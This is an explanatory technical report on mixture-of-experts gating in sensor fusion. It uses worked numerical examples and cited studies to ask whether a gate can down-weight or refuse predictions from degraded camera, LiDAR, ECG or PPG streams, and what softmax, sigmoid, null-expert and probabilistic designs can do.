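# Mixture-of-experts gating as a way to refuse predictions from degraded inputs: evidence and limits

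## What is a mixture of experts, and what does its gate do?

A mixture of experts is a machine-learning model made of several smaller networks, called experts, and another network, called the gate, which sets the weight of each expert for each input. In the models relevant to this report, each expert usually processes data from a single sensor. Engineers hope that when a sensor's data degrade, the gate will give that sensor's expert less weight, so that the model in effect refuses to predict from those data.

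A car might detect other vehicles with a camera and a LiDAR, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. Each produces a sensor stream, which many papers call a modality. In fog, both sensors keep running, but the camera images turn grey and some of the laser measurements are wrong. *FusionSense* (2026), a paper on processing data close to the sensor, lists fog, glare and low light among the conditions that can impair individual streams and change which one is most informative.

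In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) tested a camera-LiDAR car detector called Focals Conv-F on clean data and in simulated fog. The fog lowered its average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding the cars without raising false alarms, from 85.92 to 45.08. A second detector, MVX-Net, dropped much less, from 78.59 to 63.03, so the harm depends on the model as well as the weather. Both detectors merge camera and LiDAR features inside one network. A mixture of experts instead gives each stream an explicit weight, which it recomputes for every input.

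### The formula, with two sensors

Jacobs (2008), in *Mixtures-of-Experts*, a teaching note by one of the method's inventors, defines the output as a weighted sum:

y = g₁(x) f₁(x) + g₂(x) f₂(x) + … + gₙ(x) fₙ(x)

Here x is the input, fᵢ(x) is expert i's output, and gᵢ(x) is the gate's weight for that expert. When each expert has its own sensor, fᵢ depends only on that sensor's part of x, while the gate usually uses data from all the sensors. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the combined output lies between the experts' outputs.

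To get weights like that, the gate first computes a raw score zᵢ for each expert, which can be any number at all, and then passes the scores through a function called softmax:

gᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where exp(z) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power z.

Suppose the camera expert estimates that the car ahead is 60 metres away and the LiDAR expert estimates 40. If the gate gives both experts the same score, each gets a weight of 0.5 and the model's answer is 50 metres. Suppose that in fog the gate instead scores the camera 0 and the LiDAR 2. Since exp(0) = 1 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39, the camera's weight is 1/(1 + 7.39), or about 0.12, and the LiDAR's is about 0.88. The answer becomes 0.12 × 60 + 0.88 × 40 = 42.4 metres. Reducing one stream's influence in this way is called down-weighting, and the model still gives an answer when it happens.

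Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 5 and 7 give the same weights as 0 and 2, so if the gate lowers both sensors' scores equally, the weights don't change. Getting the model to give no answer at all (abstention) therefore takes some mechanism beyond this formula. A softmax weight also never reaches zero. To reduce the camera's weight to 1%, the gate needs a score gap of about 4.6. Even then, if the fogged camera expert produces an absurd estimate such as 600 metres, that 1% raises the answer from 40 metres to 45.6.

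Blending all the experts by weight, as above, is soft gating. Hard routing keeps only the expert with the highest score, or the highest few, and drops the rest. In the fog example, hard routing gives exactly 40 metres because it drops the absurd camera reading. But if it chooses wrongly, the dropped experts can't compensate. Guo (2019), in *Latent Variable Algorithms for Multimodal Learning and Sensor Fusion*, preferred soft weights partly because sound and picture can each make up for some of what the other has lost when both are noisy but their noise is unrelated. Guo's other reason was that a soft blend trains by ordinary gradient descent, whereas a random choice of one expert is harder to train because the usual ways of estimating its effect on the error are slow and unstable.

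Designs also differ in what they blend. The car example mixes finished predictions. Many networks mix features instead, meaning the lists of numbers that an expert extracts on the way to a prediction. Krishnan and Janakiraman (2026), in *CardioFusion-AI*, built both kinds to estimate heart rate from two wearable sensors, an electrocardiogram (ECG) and an optical pulse sensor (PPG). One of their models mixes predictions:

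y = w₁ y₁ + w₂ y₂

where y₁ and y₂ are the two heart-rate estimates. The weights w₁ and w₂ come out of training as one fixed pair, the same for every input. These are static weights, the simplest rival to a gate. Another of their models has a real gate and mixes features:

y = h(g₁ e₁ + g₂ e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are lists of 64 numbers, one list per sensor, and h is a small network that turns the blended list into a heart rate. The gate computes g₁ and g₂ anew for each eight-second window.

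Whether the gate mixes predictions or features affects how to read its weights. In a mix of predictions, a weight of 0.12 means that the expert supplies 12% of the weighted average, and anyone can check the sum. In a mix of features, h comes between the weighted sum and the prediction. A stream with a low weight but large feature values can still change the result a lot, so the weight is only a rough guide to influence.

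### From vowels to sensors

In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues set out the method in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, developing an idea that Robert Jacobs and Geoffrey Hinton had first presented in 1988. The aim was to stop different parts of a task from interfering with each other when a single network has to learn all of them, not to handle broken sensors. The paper tested the method on telling apart four vowels, spoken by 75 people, using two resonant frequencies of the voice. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts needed about 1,100 passes through the training data, compared with 2,200 to 2,400 for ordinary networks of similar size, and all reached 90% accuracy on new speakers. The experts divided the work by themselves, with some handling one pair of similar vowels and some the other, and only two or three had noticeable weight by the end of each run.

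In that design every expert receives the same input, so a bad measurement would reach all of them and no choice of weights could avoid it. But the gate can receive a different input from the experts. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) gave the experts only the voice frequencies, and gave the gate only whether the speaker was a man, woman or child and the range of that person's voice. On ten vowels from new speakers, the mixture got 6.2% wrong, while a single network with all the same information got 16.1% wrong.

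Most people today encounter the term "mixture of experts" in connection with large language models, where it means something rather different. The gate, usually called a router, handles one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and sends it to a few experts from a large pool. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, describes a hard selection followed by a soft blend. The gate keeps the k experts with the highest scores, applies softmax to those scores alone, and adds up the weighted outputs. Kimi K2, one of the models in Li's survey, has 384 experts and uses 8 per token, so only 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters are active for each token. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a similar design that uses 8 of 256 experts and 9.8 billion of 229.9 billion parameters per token.

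In language models, the main aim is to make the model bigger without increasing the computation per token. The 1991 kind of mixture saves no computation, because every expert runs on every input, even when its weight is near zero. Designers of language models also push their routers to spread tokens fairly evenly, because an overloaded expert slows the hardware down. A sensor gate must be free to weight its experts unevenly. If the camera is useless for an hour, its expert should get almost no weight during that time.

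The two families overlap. *Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuum from experts reserved for one kind of data to shared pools with token-by-token routing. In some shared pools, experts come to handle mainly images or mainly text without being assigned to either. But the success of routing in language models is not evidence that a gate can detect a bad sensor, which is a different task.

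Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate, adopted the 1991 idea with one change. Guo explains that each expert receives only its own sensor's stream, while the gate receives all of them. In early versions, the weights responded little to the data. In *Choosing Smartly*, Mees, Eitel and Burgard (2017) mention a 2011 pedestrian detector with constant weights and a 2012 one that set its weights by how much information was missing from a stream. Their own detector learned the weighting from the experts' features.

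A mobile robot carried a Kinect, which records colour images and depth. To detect people, the system used one expert for colour and one for depth. Over 1,066 frames, the robot drove from a dark indoor scene into a dim street, with abrupt changes of light and a lot of motion blur. In one dark indoor frame, the gate gave the colour expert a weight of 0.38 and the depth expert 0.62. Outdoors it generally gave more weight to colour, which makes sense because a distant pedestrian hardly showed in the depth image.

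| Method, on the robot's test drive | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Colour expert alone | 70.0 |
| Depth expert alone | 71.6 |
| Plain average of the two | 71.1 |
| Hard switching to the gate's preferred expert | 71.0 |
| Joint network trained on both sets of features | 72.0 |
| Soft gating | 80.4 |

The gap between the last row and the others is large. Hard switching did no better than the depth expert alone, so the gain came from blending. In a scene too dark for a camera, the gate still gave the colour expert a weight of 0.38, which is far from refusing its prediction. These results also come from a single drive by one robot. On an older dataset from a university hallway, with a third stream for motion added, the same kind of gate beat the joint network by only 0.6 of a point.

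The second demonstration, from April 2019, shows a gate reacting to a fault that starts and stops at known moments. Guo's task was to decide, frame by frame, whether a person on video is speaking. Three experts handled the sound, the image of the face, and the movement between frames. Guo corrupted 20 to 30 consecutive frames in each three-second video by putting a square patch over part of the face and changing its brightness, roughly as a shadow or spotlight might. Guo also mixed three other voices into the sound throughout, as loud as the speaker's.

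Guo reports the weights in detail for one clip, in which the video becomes corrupted at frame 22. The audio expert's weight rises there, and the image and movement experts' weights drop. At frame 51 the picture clears, and the image expert's weight climbs until it is the largest of the three. The clip runs at 25 frames a second, so all of this happens in little more than a second.

This example is only one clip from a pilot study that trained and tested on four speakers. For most of the clip, a single expert held nearly all the weight, which Guo suspects may be due as much to softmax's tendency to concentrate weight as to differences between the sensors. With the three-voice noise, the simplest gated model was right on 96.25% of test frames, compared with 91.1% for sound alone. A more complex gated model with memory of earlier frames was right on only 85.7%, so adding a gate did not guarantee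 an improvement over the best single sensor.

### Missing and degraded streams

A degraded stream still delivers data, but the data are corrupted, for example by noise, bias or slow drift. Guo's patched video and the robot's camera images in the dark were both degraded streams. A missing stream delivers nothing, or only a placeholder. *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation* (2026), a study of radio links that rely on several sensors, represents a missing stream by replacing every value with zero. Krishnan and Janakiraman use a noise floor, which is faint noise with no trace of a heartbeat. They degrade streams at three levels of severity, and they corrupt the ECG with a mix of random noise, a slowly wandering baseline and bursts like those caused by body movement. Both conditions can occur together, and the radio study trains on cases where one sensor is degraded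 and another is missing.

A missing stream is easier to detect than a degraded one, because it appears as a block of zeros, which a working sensor wouldn't send. Thai and colleagues point out that a camera and a LiDAR can both stay connected, synchronised and calibrated while their observations deteriorate. The networks reading them still output features of the expected shape, so the fault isn't apparent in later stages of processing.

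A missing stream should get no weight, but the right weight for a degraded one depends on what information is left. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), another camera-LiDAR study, notes that a corrupted sensor may retain some information that a detector can use. Degradation is often the milder problem, but not always. *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026), which tested several kinds of sensor, found that partly corrupted input from RFID, the radio tags used in shop security, can do more harm than no input, probably because the misleading signal interferes with the good ones.

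## Can a gate refuse to predict, or only shift its trust?

When fog spoils the camera images but leaves the LiDAR data usable, a gate can shift weight from the camera expert to the LiDAR expert. In heavier fog, both streams may be useless. The model should then abstain from estimating distance, and the car should slow down or hand control to the driver. A softmax gate can't abstain, because its weights always sum to one, even when neither expert should be trusted.

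Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, because adding the same number c to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(c), which cancels. If the gate gives both experts a score of 2, each gets a weight of 0.5. If both streams then degrade and both scores drop to −8, each expert still gets 0.5. If the camera expert estimates 60 metres and the LiDAR expert estimates 40, the model outputs 50 metres in both situations.

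An engineer can't conclude from raw scores of −8 that an input is bad, because ordinary training gives the overall level of the scores no meaning. Training adjusts the gate to reduce the model's error, and adding the same amount to every score changes neither the output nor the error. A gate that gave both experts −8 on good data and 2 on bad data would be just as accurate as one that did the reverse.

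Adding sensors doesn't remove the limit, because the weights must add up to one however many streams there are. A stream can lose weight only if another gains it. Hard routing has the same problem. With scores of −8 and −9, it keeps the first expert and drops the second, even if both are bad.

### A separate weight for each stream

One way out is to compute each weight from its own score alone, using the sigmoid function:

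σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

A sigmoid also turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1, but the weights don't have to add up to one, so they can all fall together. Two scores of 2 give weights of 0.88 each, and two scores of −8 give about 0.0003 each. *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition via Cross-Attention and Gated Fusion* (2026) describes a system for recognising hesitation in people that computes one sigmoid weight for each of three streams and adds up the weighted features.

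Low weights alone still don't stop the model from answering. If it mixes predictions, it reports that the car ahead in thick fog is 0.000335 × 60 + 0.000335 × 40, or about 0.03 metres, away. If it mixes features, they all shrink towards zero, and the network that follows turns them into some default prediction. In a heart-rate monitor, that default might be an ordinary heart rate, which would make the failure hard to notice.

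The obvious fix is to divide each weight by the sum of the weights, so that they add up to one again. This restores the distance to 50 metres, but it also restores the original problem, because 0.0003 and 0.0003 become 0.5 and 0.5. *Rethinking Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts with Sigmoid Gating Function* (Pham, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes this division in its formula. Its experts output class probabilities, so the weights have to add up to one for the mixture to be a valid set of probabilities. The paper is about how softmax makes experts compete, so that a few can dominate while others go underused, and does not address refusal. It proves that in some cases a sigmoid gate needs far less data than a softmax gate to learn its experts.

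When scores are very low, a sigmoid gate whose outputs are divided by their sum behaves almost like a softmax gate, because σ(z) is then almost equal to exp(z). Whether the overall level of trust survives therefore depends on whether the designers divide by the sum, and readers can't tell that from the term "sigmoid gate" alone.

*Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) keeps the weights undivided and makes use of their overall level. Its method checks whether a recorded robot demonstration matches the task on its label. For each stream m, a predictor assigns probabilities to C possible tasks, and the stream's reliability is

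r_m = 1 − H_m / log C

where H_m is the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how evenly they spread over the tasks. With four tasks, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a reliability of 0.88. Probabilities of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24 give 0.002.

The method then adds up the logarithms of the streams' probabilities, each multiplied by its reliability, and picks the task with the highest total. If every stream has the second set of probabilities, the totals are almost identical, but the method still picks the first task. It therefore has a separate rule that can flag a recording as "noisy" when reliabilities are near zero, whichever task has the highest total. This rule amounts to a refusal, but it can miss corrupted streams because reliability depends only on how sharp a stream's prediction is. A corrupted stream that leads to a confident wrong prediction keeps a high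 weight and isn't flagged.

### An expert for "no answer"

Another solution keeps softmax but adds one more expert, which stands for "no answer" and always has a score of 0. Shifting all the other scores by the same amount now changes the weights, because this score stays fixed. With scores of 2, 2 and 0, the "no answer" expert gets a weight of 0.06. With −8, −8 and 0, it gets 0.999. If there is only one real expert, with score z, its weight is exp(z)/(exp(z) + 1), which is the sigmoid again.

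| Gate | Weights for scores 2 and 2 | Weights for scores −8 and −8 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Sigmoid | 0.88 and 0.88 | 0.0003 and 0.0003 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the sum | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Softmax with a "no answer" expert | 0.47 and 0.47, with 0.06 for "no answer" | 0.0003 and 0.0003, with 0.999 for "no answer" |

*AdaMoE* (2024) does something similar in language models. It adds "null experts", which output zero by default, to the pool that a router chooses from. A null expert requires no computation. If the router picks only null experts for a token, the token in effect skips that layer, but the rest of the network still produces an answer. The purpose is to save computation on easy tokens, not to refuse hard ones.

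To turn a null expert into a means of refusal, designers have to change the training. Under an ordinary error measure, an output of zero is just a bad prediction, so the gate would learn to avoid it. The training loss needs a price for refusing, for example

loss = g₀ c + g₁ L₁ + g₂ L₂

where g₀ is the weight of "no answer", c is the price, and L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the two real experts. Suppose c is 0.1. On a clear day, when the experts' expected losses are 0.02 and 0.05, the loss is lowest with all the weight on the first expert. In thick fog, with expected losses of 0.4 and 0.3, it is lowest with all the weight on "no answer". The gate can learn this only if the training data include cases where every stream is bad. And when the system is running, something still has to convert a high g₀ into an actual refusal.

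Some designs fall back on a trusted source instead. Ovanger, Harris and Keitt (2026), in *Adaptive Evidence Weighting for Audio-Spatiotemporal Fusion*, identify birds from a sound recording, with help from the place and date. For each species y, their model computes

log p(y) = log p_audio(y) + ω log p_context(y)

and then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. The gate sets ω for each recording, using a sigmoid multiplied by a learned upper limit. As ω approaches zero, the answer becomes that of the audio classifier alone, so useless information about place and date needn't do any harm.

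On a benchmark of 264 species, this gate raised accuracy from 0.806 for audio alone to 0.826, while a static weight reached only 0.808. The gate adjusts only the weight of the context, and the audio classifier always counts in full. If wind drowns out the bird and the place and date fit dozens of species, the model still predicts one. Ovanger and colleagues write that their method adjusts the influence of the context "rather than abstaining".

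### Multiplying experts, with a prior

In a product of experts, each expert outputs a bell curve instead of a single number. The curve's mean μ is the expert's estimate, and its precision τ (one divided by the variance) is higher when the curve is narrower. The model multiplies the experts' curves together with the prior, which is the curve the model starts with before it receives any data.

Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, built such a model for two hospital tasks: detecting an enlarged heart and predicting death within 48 hours. For each stream m, a small network computes a weight r_m between 0 and 1, which scales down that expert's precision. The result is another bell curve, with

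fused precision: τ_f = τ₀ + Σ r_m τ_m

fused mean: μ_f = (τ₀ μ₀ + Σ r_m τ_m μ_m) / τ_f

where μ₀ and τ₀ belong to the prior and Σ means the sum over all the available streams. If a stream is missing, the model simply leaves its expert out of both sums.

In one example, the prior has mean 0 and precision 1, and two experts each have mean 2 and precision 4. With both weights at 1, the fused precision is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, the variance is 1/9 = 0.11, and the mean is (0 + 8 + 8)/9 = 1.78, close to the experts' mean of 2. If both weights drop to 0.05, the fused precision is 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, the variance is 1/1.4 = 0.71, and the mean is (0 + 0.4 + 0.4)/1.4 = 0.57.

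When trust in both streams falls, the estimate moves towards the prior and the variance rises, which can't happen with softmax weights. The prior has the same role as the "no answer" expert. Its weight in the fused mean is 1/9 in the first case and 5/7 in the second. Without it, the fused mean would be 2 in both cases, because the equal weights would cancel, although the variance would still rise.

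Palo and colleagues prove that this behaviour is general. Lowering any stream's weight always raises the fused variance, and removing a stream can never reduce it. As an expert's weight r_m approaches zero, a change in its mean has less and less effect on the fused mean. This last result assumes r_m stays the same when the mean changes. In the actual model, the network that computes r_m takes the expert's mean and variance as inputs, so a disturbance that shifts the mean can also change the weight.

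The fused variance doesn't warn of disagreement between experts, because the formula for precision doesn't include their means. If the two experts in the example had means of 10 and −6 instead of 2 and 2, then with weights of 1 the fused mean would still be (40 − 24)/9 = 1.78 and the variance would still be 0.11, even though the experts now contradict each other.

The weight r_m is also not a reliable measure of sensor quality. Only its product with the precision, r_m τ_m, enters the formulas, so a weight of 0.5 with a precision of 8 has the same effect as a weight of 1 with a precision of 4. The two can't be distinguished by training on the task alone. In the corruption tests, r_m fell for some kinds of bad data but stayed level or rose for others.

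Even if the variance responded perfectly, this model would still make a prediction for every patient. Its bell curves describe 32 internal features, but the network that makes the final prediction receives only their fused means. When the variance of a feature rises from 0.11 to 0.71, that network receives 0.57 instead of 1.78 and computes a probability of death or disease as usual. If all of a patient's streams have weights near zero, all 32 means are near zero too, and the network still computes a probability from them. A designer could add a rule that blocks predictions based on the variance, but Palo and colleagues didn't test whether the fused variance is well calibrated.

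### The rule that refuses

To abstain, a system needs a score for how risky it would be to answer each input, and a threshold beyond which it gives no answer. Chow's rule is the standard way to set that threshold.

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and refusing costs c. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, then answering costs 1 − p on average. Refusing is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than c, so the rule is to refuse whenever

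p < 1 − c

If a false diagnosis does ten times as much harm as sending the case to a doctor, c is 0.1 and the model should answer only when p is at least 0.9. If sending the case to a doctor does more harm, c is higher and the model should refuse fewer cases, which raises coverage. With two possible answers, the better one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the model should never refuse if c is 0.5 or more.

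The same reasoning works for predicting numbers, with squared error as the penalty for answering. If the model predicts the mean, its expected squared error is the variance. If the bell curve in the earlier example described the quantity to be predicted, and the penalty for refusing were 0.5, the model would answer when the variance was 0.11 and refuse when it was 0.71.

A gate weight differs from these quantities because it is only an expert's share of the average. A weight of 0.88 for the LiDAR expert doesn't mean that expert has an 88% chance of being right. Chow's rule requires calibrated probabilities, and a poorly calibrated model that assigns 95% confidence to predictions that are right 70% of the time will answer when it should refuse. If designers choose the threshold by testing on separate data, they don't need calibrated probabilities, only a score that ranks risky inputs above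 safe ones.

Even ranking inputs by confidence can fail. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, a model that answers questions about images, on questions that it sometimes lacked the evidence to answer. The model abstained when its highest softmax probability fell below a threshold. These probabilities ranked the questions about as well as chance, and they were so close together that the best threshold refused every question, including the answerable ones.

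### Can the gate's own spread be the score?

A gate already produces weights, so it would be convenient to use them as the score too. The usual idea is that a prediction is reliable when one expert has nearly all the weight and unreliable when the weights are even. Two measures of this spread are one minus the largest weight and the entropy of the weights. *GEMINUS* (2025), an autonomous-driving system, divides the entropy by its maximum, so that 0 means all the weight is on one expert and 1 means the weights are equal. It uses the result to recognise ambiguous scenes and route them accordingly, not to refuse them.

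With one expert per sensor, the idea has a flaw. Two sensors that both work well may get equal weights, which is the largest possible spread, but the spread is just as large if both fail equally. And if the camera scores −8 and the LiDAR, nearly as useless, scores −4, the weights are 0.02 and 0.98, which looks like confidence. The spread measures only how evenly the gate divides weight between the sensors, so it has the same limit as the softmax weights it comes from.

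Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tried one minus the largest weight as a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The models were trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. One model was a mixture of five experts that all used the same image features. Ray then mixed in pictures of house numbers, other kinds of objects, and random noise, and measured how well each score separated them from ordinary test photographs. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

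| Score | House numbers | Other objects | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the largest gate weight | 0.7207 | 0.6440 | 0.7488 | 0.7045 |
| One minus the highest class probability, single ordinary network | 0.8593 | 0.8266 | 0.9135 | 0.8665 |
| Disagreement among five separate networks | 0.8769 | 0.8779 | 0.8934 | 0.8827 |

The gate's score was the second worst of the twelve that Ray compared. Even pure noise scored lower than a familiar image about a quarter of the time. The mixture classified 88.4% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 87.1% for the single network, so the problem seems to be the score rather than the classifier. The comparison is imperfect because there is no result for the mixture's own class probabilities, and Ray trained each of these baseline models only once, apart from the five-network ensemble.

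A test on road scenes gave a similar result. In *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025) combined one expert trained on city streets with another trained on motorways, then tested the mixture on 1,421 images of an "ambiguous" road type absent from the training data. The entropy of the gate's weights was almost the same as on familiar roads, even though their spread should be most likely to work as a warning when neither expert is the obvious choice. The entropy of the combined prediction was a more dependable measure of uncertainty. In both this experiment and Ray's, all the experts received the same images, so neither directly tests a gate that chooses between sensors.

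A score based on the gate also has to add information to the model's own confidence. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers*, tested this in a network whose weights select among earlier layers instead of experts. Over 24 training runs, they tried to predict which image classifications were correct. A predictor that used both the model's confidence and the entropy of the weights did slightly worse than one that used confidence alone. It did beat the same predictor with the entropies shuffled among the images, so the entropy would have seemed useful if that had been the only control.

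Liang and colleagues then planted an artificial signal of known strength in the data to see whether their method would find it. At the highest strength they tried, the predictor recovered only 24% to 59% of the possible gain, depending on the network and dataset. So the entropy may contain information that their test was too weak to detect.

The best results so far come from changing the gate. In *Variational Routing*, Li and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned three language models on one set of science questions and tried to detect questions from other sets, including medicine and law. The entropy of the standard routers' weights gave average AUROCs of 0.637 to 0.677. They added a small network that learns the uncertainty of the router's pre-softmax scores, and used the total variance of those scores instead of the entropy. This raised the averages to between 0.733 and 0.773. Most of the improvement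 came from distant subjects. In Granite, one of the three models, the AUROC rose from 0.679 to 0.844 for medical questions and from 0.633 to 0.709 for harder science questions, but stayed at about 0.61 for easy science questions.

In another version, Li and Wicker kept the entropy of the weights as the score but trained a network to set a temperature for each input. The temperature is a number that divides all the gate's scores before softmax, so a higher temperature makes the weights more even. Training favoured high temperatures except where the right answer depended on choosing particular experts. The entropy then reached AUROCs of 0.729 to 0.773, about as good as the variance. The entropy of a gate's weights can therefore be informative, but here it needed extra training. The test inputs were also unfamiliar quiz questions, not data from a failing sensor.

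## What does a gate learn about sensor quality from the task alone?

Most gates learn without any information about which sensors are working. The training data consist of sensor readings and correct answers, and an algorithm adjusts the gate and the experts together until the model's predictions come close to those answers. Such a gate can learn about sensor quality only from the error in the final prediction. Some designers also label simulated faults or give the gate a separate quality signal.

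### How the error changes the weights

Suppose a model blends two heart-rate estimates, one from an ECG and one from an optical sensor (PPG). If t is the true heart rate and y is the blend, the usual squared loss is

L = ½(y − t)²

where the ½ only makes the algebra tidier. Training depends on how L would change if the score zᵢ went up slightly. Under softmax, a higher zᵢ raises expert i's weight and takes weight from the others, which pulls the blend towards expert i's prediction at a rate of gᵢ(fᵢ − y). Multiplying that rate by the blend's error, y − t, gives the gradient:

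dL/dzᵢ = gᵢ (y − t)(fᵢ − y)

Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, derive an equivalent formula for experts that output lists of numbers. Training moves each score against its gradient, so a positive gradient lowers the score. An expert loses weight if the blend is too high or too low and the expert's own prediction is even further off in the same direction.

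Suppose the true heart rate is 70 beats per minute. The ECG expert predicts 72 with a weight of 0.7. The PPG sensor has slipped on the wrist, and its expert predicts 90 with a weight of 0.3. The blend is 77.4, and the gradient on the PPG score is 0.3 × 7.4 × 12.6, or about 28. If a training step moves each score by 0.01 times its gradient, the PPG expert's weight falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Further steps push it towards zero, because no blend of 72 and 90 is closer to 70 than 72 alone.

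The slipped sensor could instead lead its expert to predict 66. That is still twice as far off as the ECG expert's 72, but the two errors have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so the blend is 70.2. The gradient on the PPG score is 0.3 × 0.2 × (−4.2), or about −0.25, so training raises the degraded stream's weight from 0.3 to one third, where the blend equals the true value of 70.

Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this for fixed experts. Unless training gets stuck at a worse blend, the gate approaches whatever weights bring the blend closest to the target. Those weights don't necessarily favour the most accurate expert, let alone the healthiest sensor.

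Jacobs and colleagues recognised in 1991 that a loss on the blend makes experts cancel one another's errors. They proposed judging each expert separately:

E = g₁(f₁ − t)² + g₂(f₂ − t)² + …

The gradient on expert i's score is then gᵢ[(fᵢ − t)² − E], so an expert gains weight if its squared error is below the weighted average, E, and loses weight if it is above. (Their vowel experiments used a logarithmic version, which makes the best-fitting expert learn fastest early in training.) The table compares the two losses for three possible PPG predictions. Only the signs can be compared between the last two columns.

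| PPG expert's prediction | Blend | Gradient on the PPG score, loss on the blend | Gradient on the PPG score, loss on each expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 77.4 | +28.0 | +83.2 |
| 66 | 70.2 | −0.25 | +2.5 |
| 70 | 71.4 | −0.59 | −0.84 |

Judging experts separately fixes the case of 66, but it still rewards accurate predictions rather than working sensors. The prediction of 70 could come from a failed PPG sensor if its expert has learned to output a typical resting heart rate whenever it finds no pulse. Both losses would raise that expert's weight on this example. The expert would lose weight over many people with different heart rates, because a constant 70 would often be wrong, but only if the training data include such a failure.

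### Faults that the training data leave out

A gate can learn to distrust the PPG during exercise only if the training data include exercise and the gate's inputs make it possible to tell exercise from rest. Suppose that the two experts' errors are random, independent and zero on average, with mean squared errors v₁ and v₂. The blend's mean squared error is then g₁²v₁ + g₂²v₂, which is lowest when

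g₁ = v₂/(v₁ + v₂)

Let the PPG expert's mean squared error be 1 at rest and 100 during exercise, and the ECG expert's be 4 throughout. The best PPG weight is 0.8 at rest and 0.04 during exercise. What the gate does during exercise depends on its training:

| Training data | PPG weight during exercise | Mean squared error during exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Rest only | 0.80 | 64.2 |
| 1% exercise, but the gate can't tell it from rest | 0.67 | 45.0 |
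| 1% exercise, and the gate can tell | 0.04 | 3.8 |

If the gate is trained only on data recorded at rest, it learns to favor the PPG, which is the better stream throughout that data. It then relies on the PPG during exercise, when the ECG alone would have had an error of 4. This assumes that the gate's scores stay the same on unfamiliar inputs. In a real network they could rise or fall, because training did not constrain them there. In the middle case, the gate amounts to a fixed weight set by each stream's average quality.

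### The neglected expert

Training changes the experts as well as the gate. Because the loss is computed on the blend, the gradient on expert i's prediction is gᵢ(y − t). An expert therefore learns slowly when its weight is low or the blend is nearly right, even if its own prediction is poor. When the experts predict 72 and 90, the gradient is 5.2 for the ECG expert and 2.2 for the PPG expert, whose error is ten times as large. If the PPG expert predicts 66 instead, its gradient is 0.06, which is positive, so training pushes the prediction down, away from the true value of 70.

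A low weight and slow learning can reinforce each other. *Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement* (2025) describes a loop in which the stream more closely linked to the right answers reduces the loss quickly and gains a higher fusion weight, which weakens the gradient that reaches the other stream. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) derives the same problem for a model without a gate, which adds up contributions from text and images. Once the text has brought the shared error close to zero, the image network's gradient vanishes too, even if its features are still poor.

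Joint training can even make a model perform worse than one that uses only the best single sensor. *SiMO* (2026) reports that a jointly trained camera-LiDAR detector did worse than LiDAR alone. According to the paper, the LiDAR branch learns faster and dominates because laser points give three-dimensional shape directly, while the camera branch has to infer it from flat images. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) points out that a model that relies on one stream is vulnerable when that stream becomes noisy or goes missing.

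Ordinary test scores can hide the neglect. Khan, Islam and Iqbal (2026), in *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier*, studied AudioFuse, a network that classifies heart-sound recordings as normal or abnormal. One branch processes the raw waveform and the other a spectrogram, which shows how the sound's frequencies change over time. A small network with no gate combines the features from both branches.

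When Khan and colleagues replaced the spectrogram with zeros in test recordings, the AUROC changed by only 0.00005. When they zeroed the waveform instead, the AUROC was 0.4868, about the same as guessing. The spectrogram branch held 72% of the network's parameters, so it didn't lack capacity, and the same kind of branch reached an AUROC of 0.9303 when they trained it alone.

If a gate had controlled this network, it could have moved all its weight to the spectrogram branch when the waveform failed, but the prediction would still have been a guess because that branch had never learned the task. Khan and colleagues restored most of the lost ability by starting joint training from branches that had already been trained separately, but they didn't show that the combined model was better than averaging the two branches' scores. When they added a strong artificial clue to the right answer in one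 input, moving the clue to the other input could switch which branch the model relied on. The full pattern of neglect appeared in only one of three sound datasets, so joint training doesn't always cause it.

A neglected expert can regain weight if conditions change during training, but the softmax makes this slow. In Xu and colleagues' two-expert model, a neglected expert that gains a steady advantage takes about nine times as long to reach a weight of 0.5 from 0.001 as from 0.01, according to their formula. Their model has a single fixed target rather than changing sensor data, so the exact ratio wouldn't carry over to a real gate.

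### NetGated's inconsistent weights

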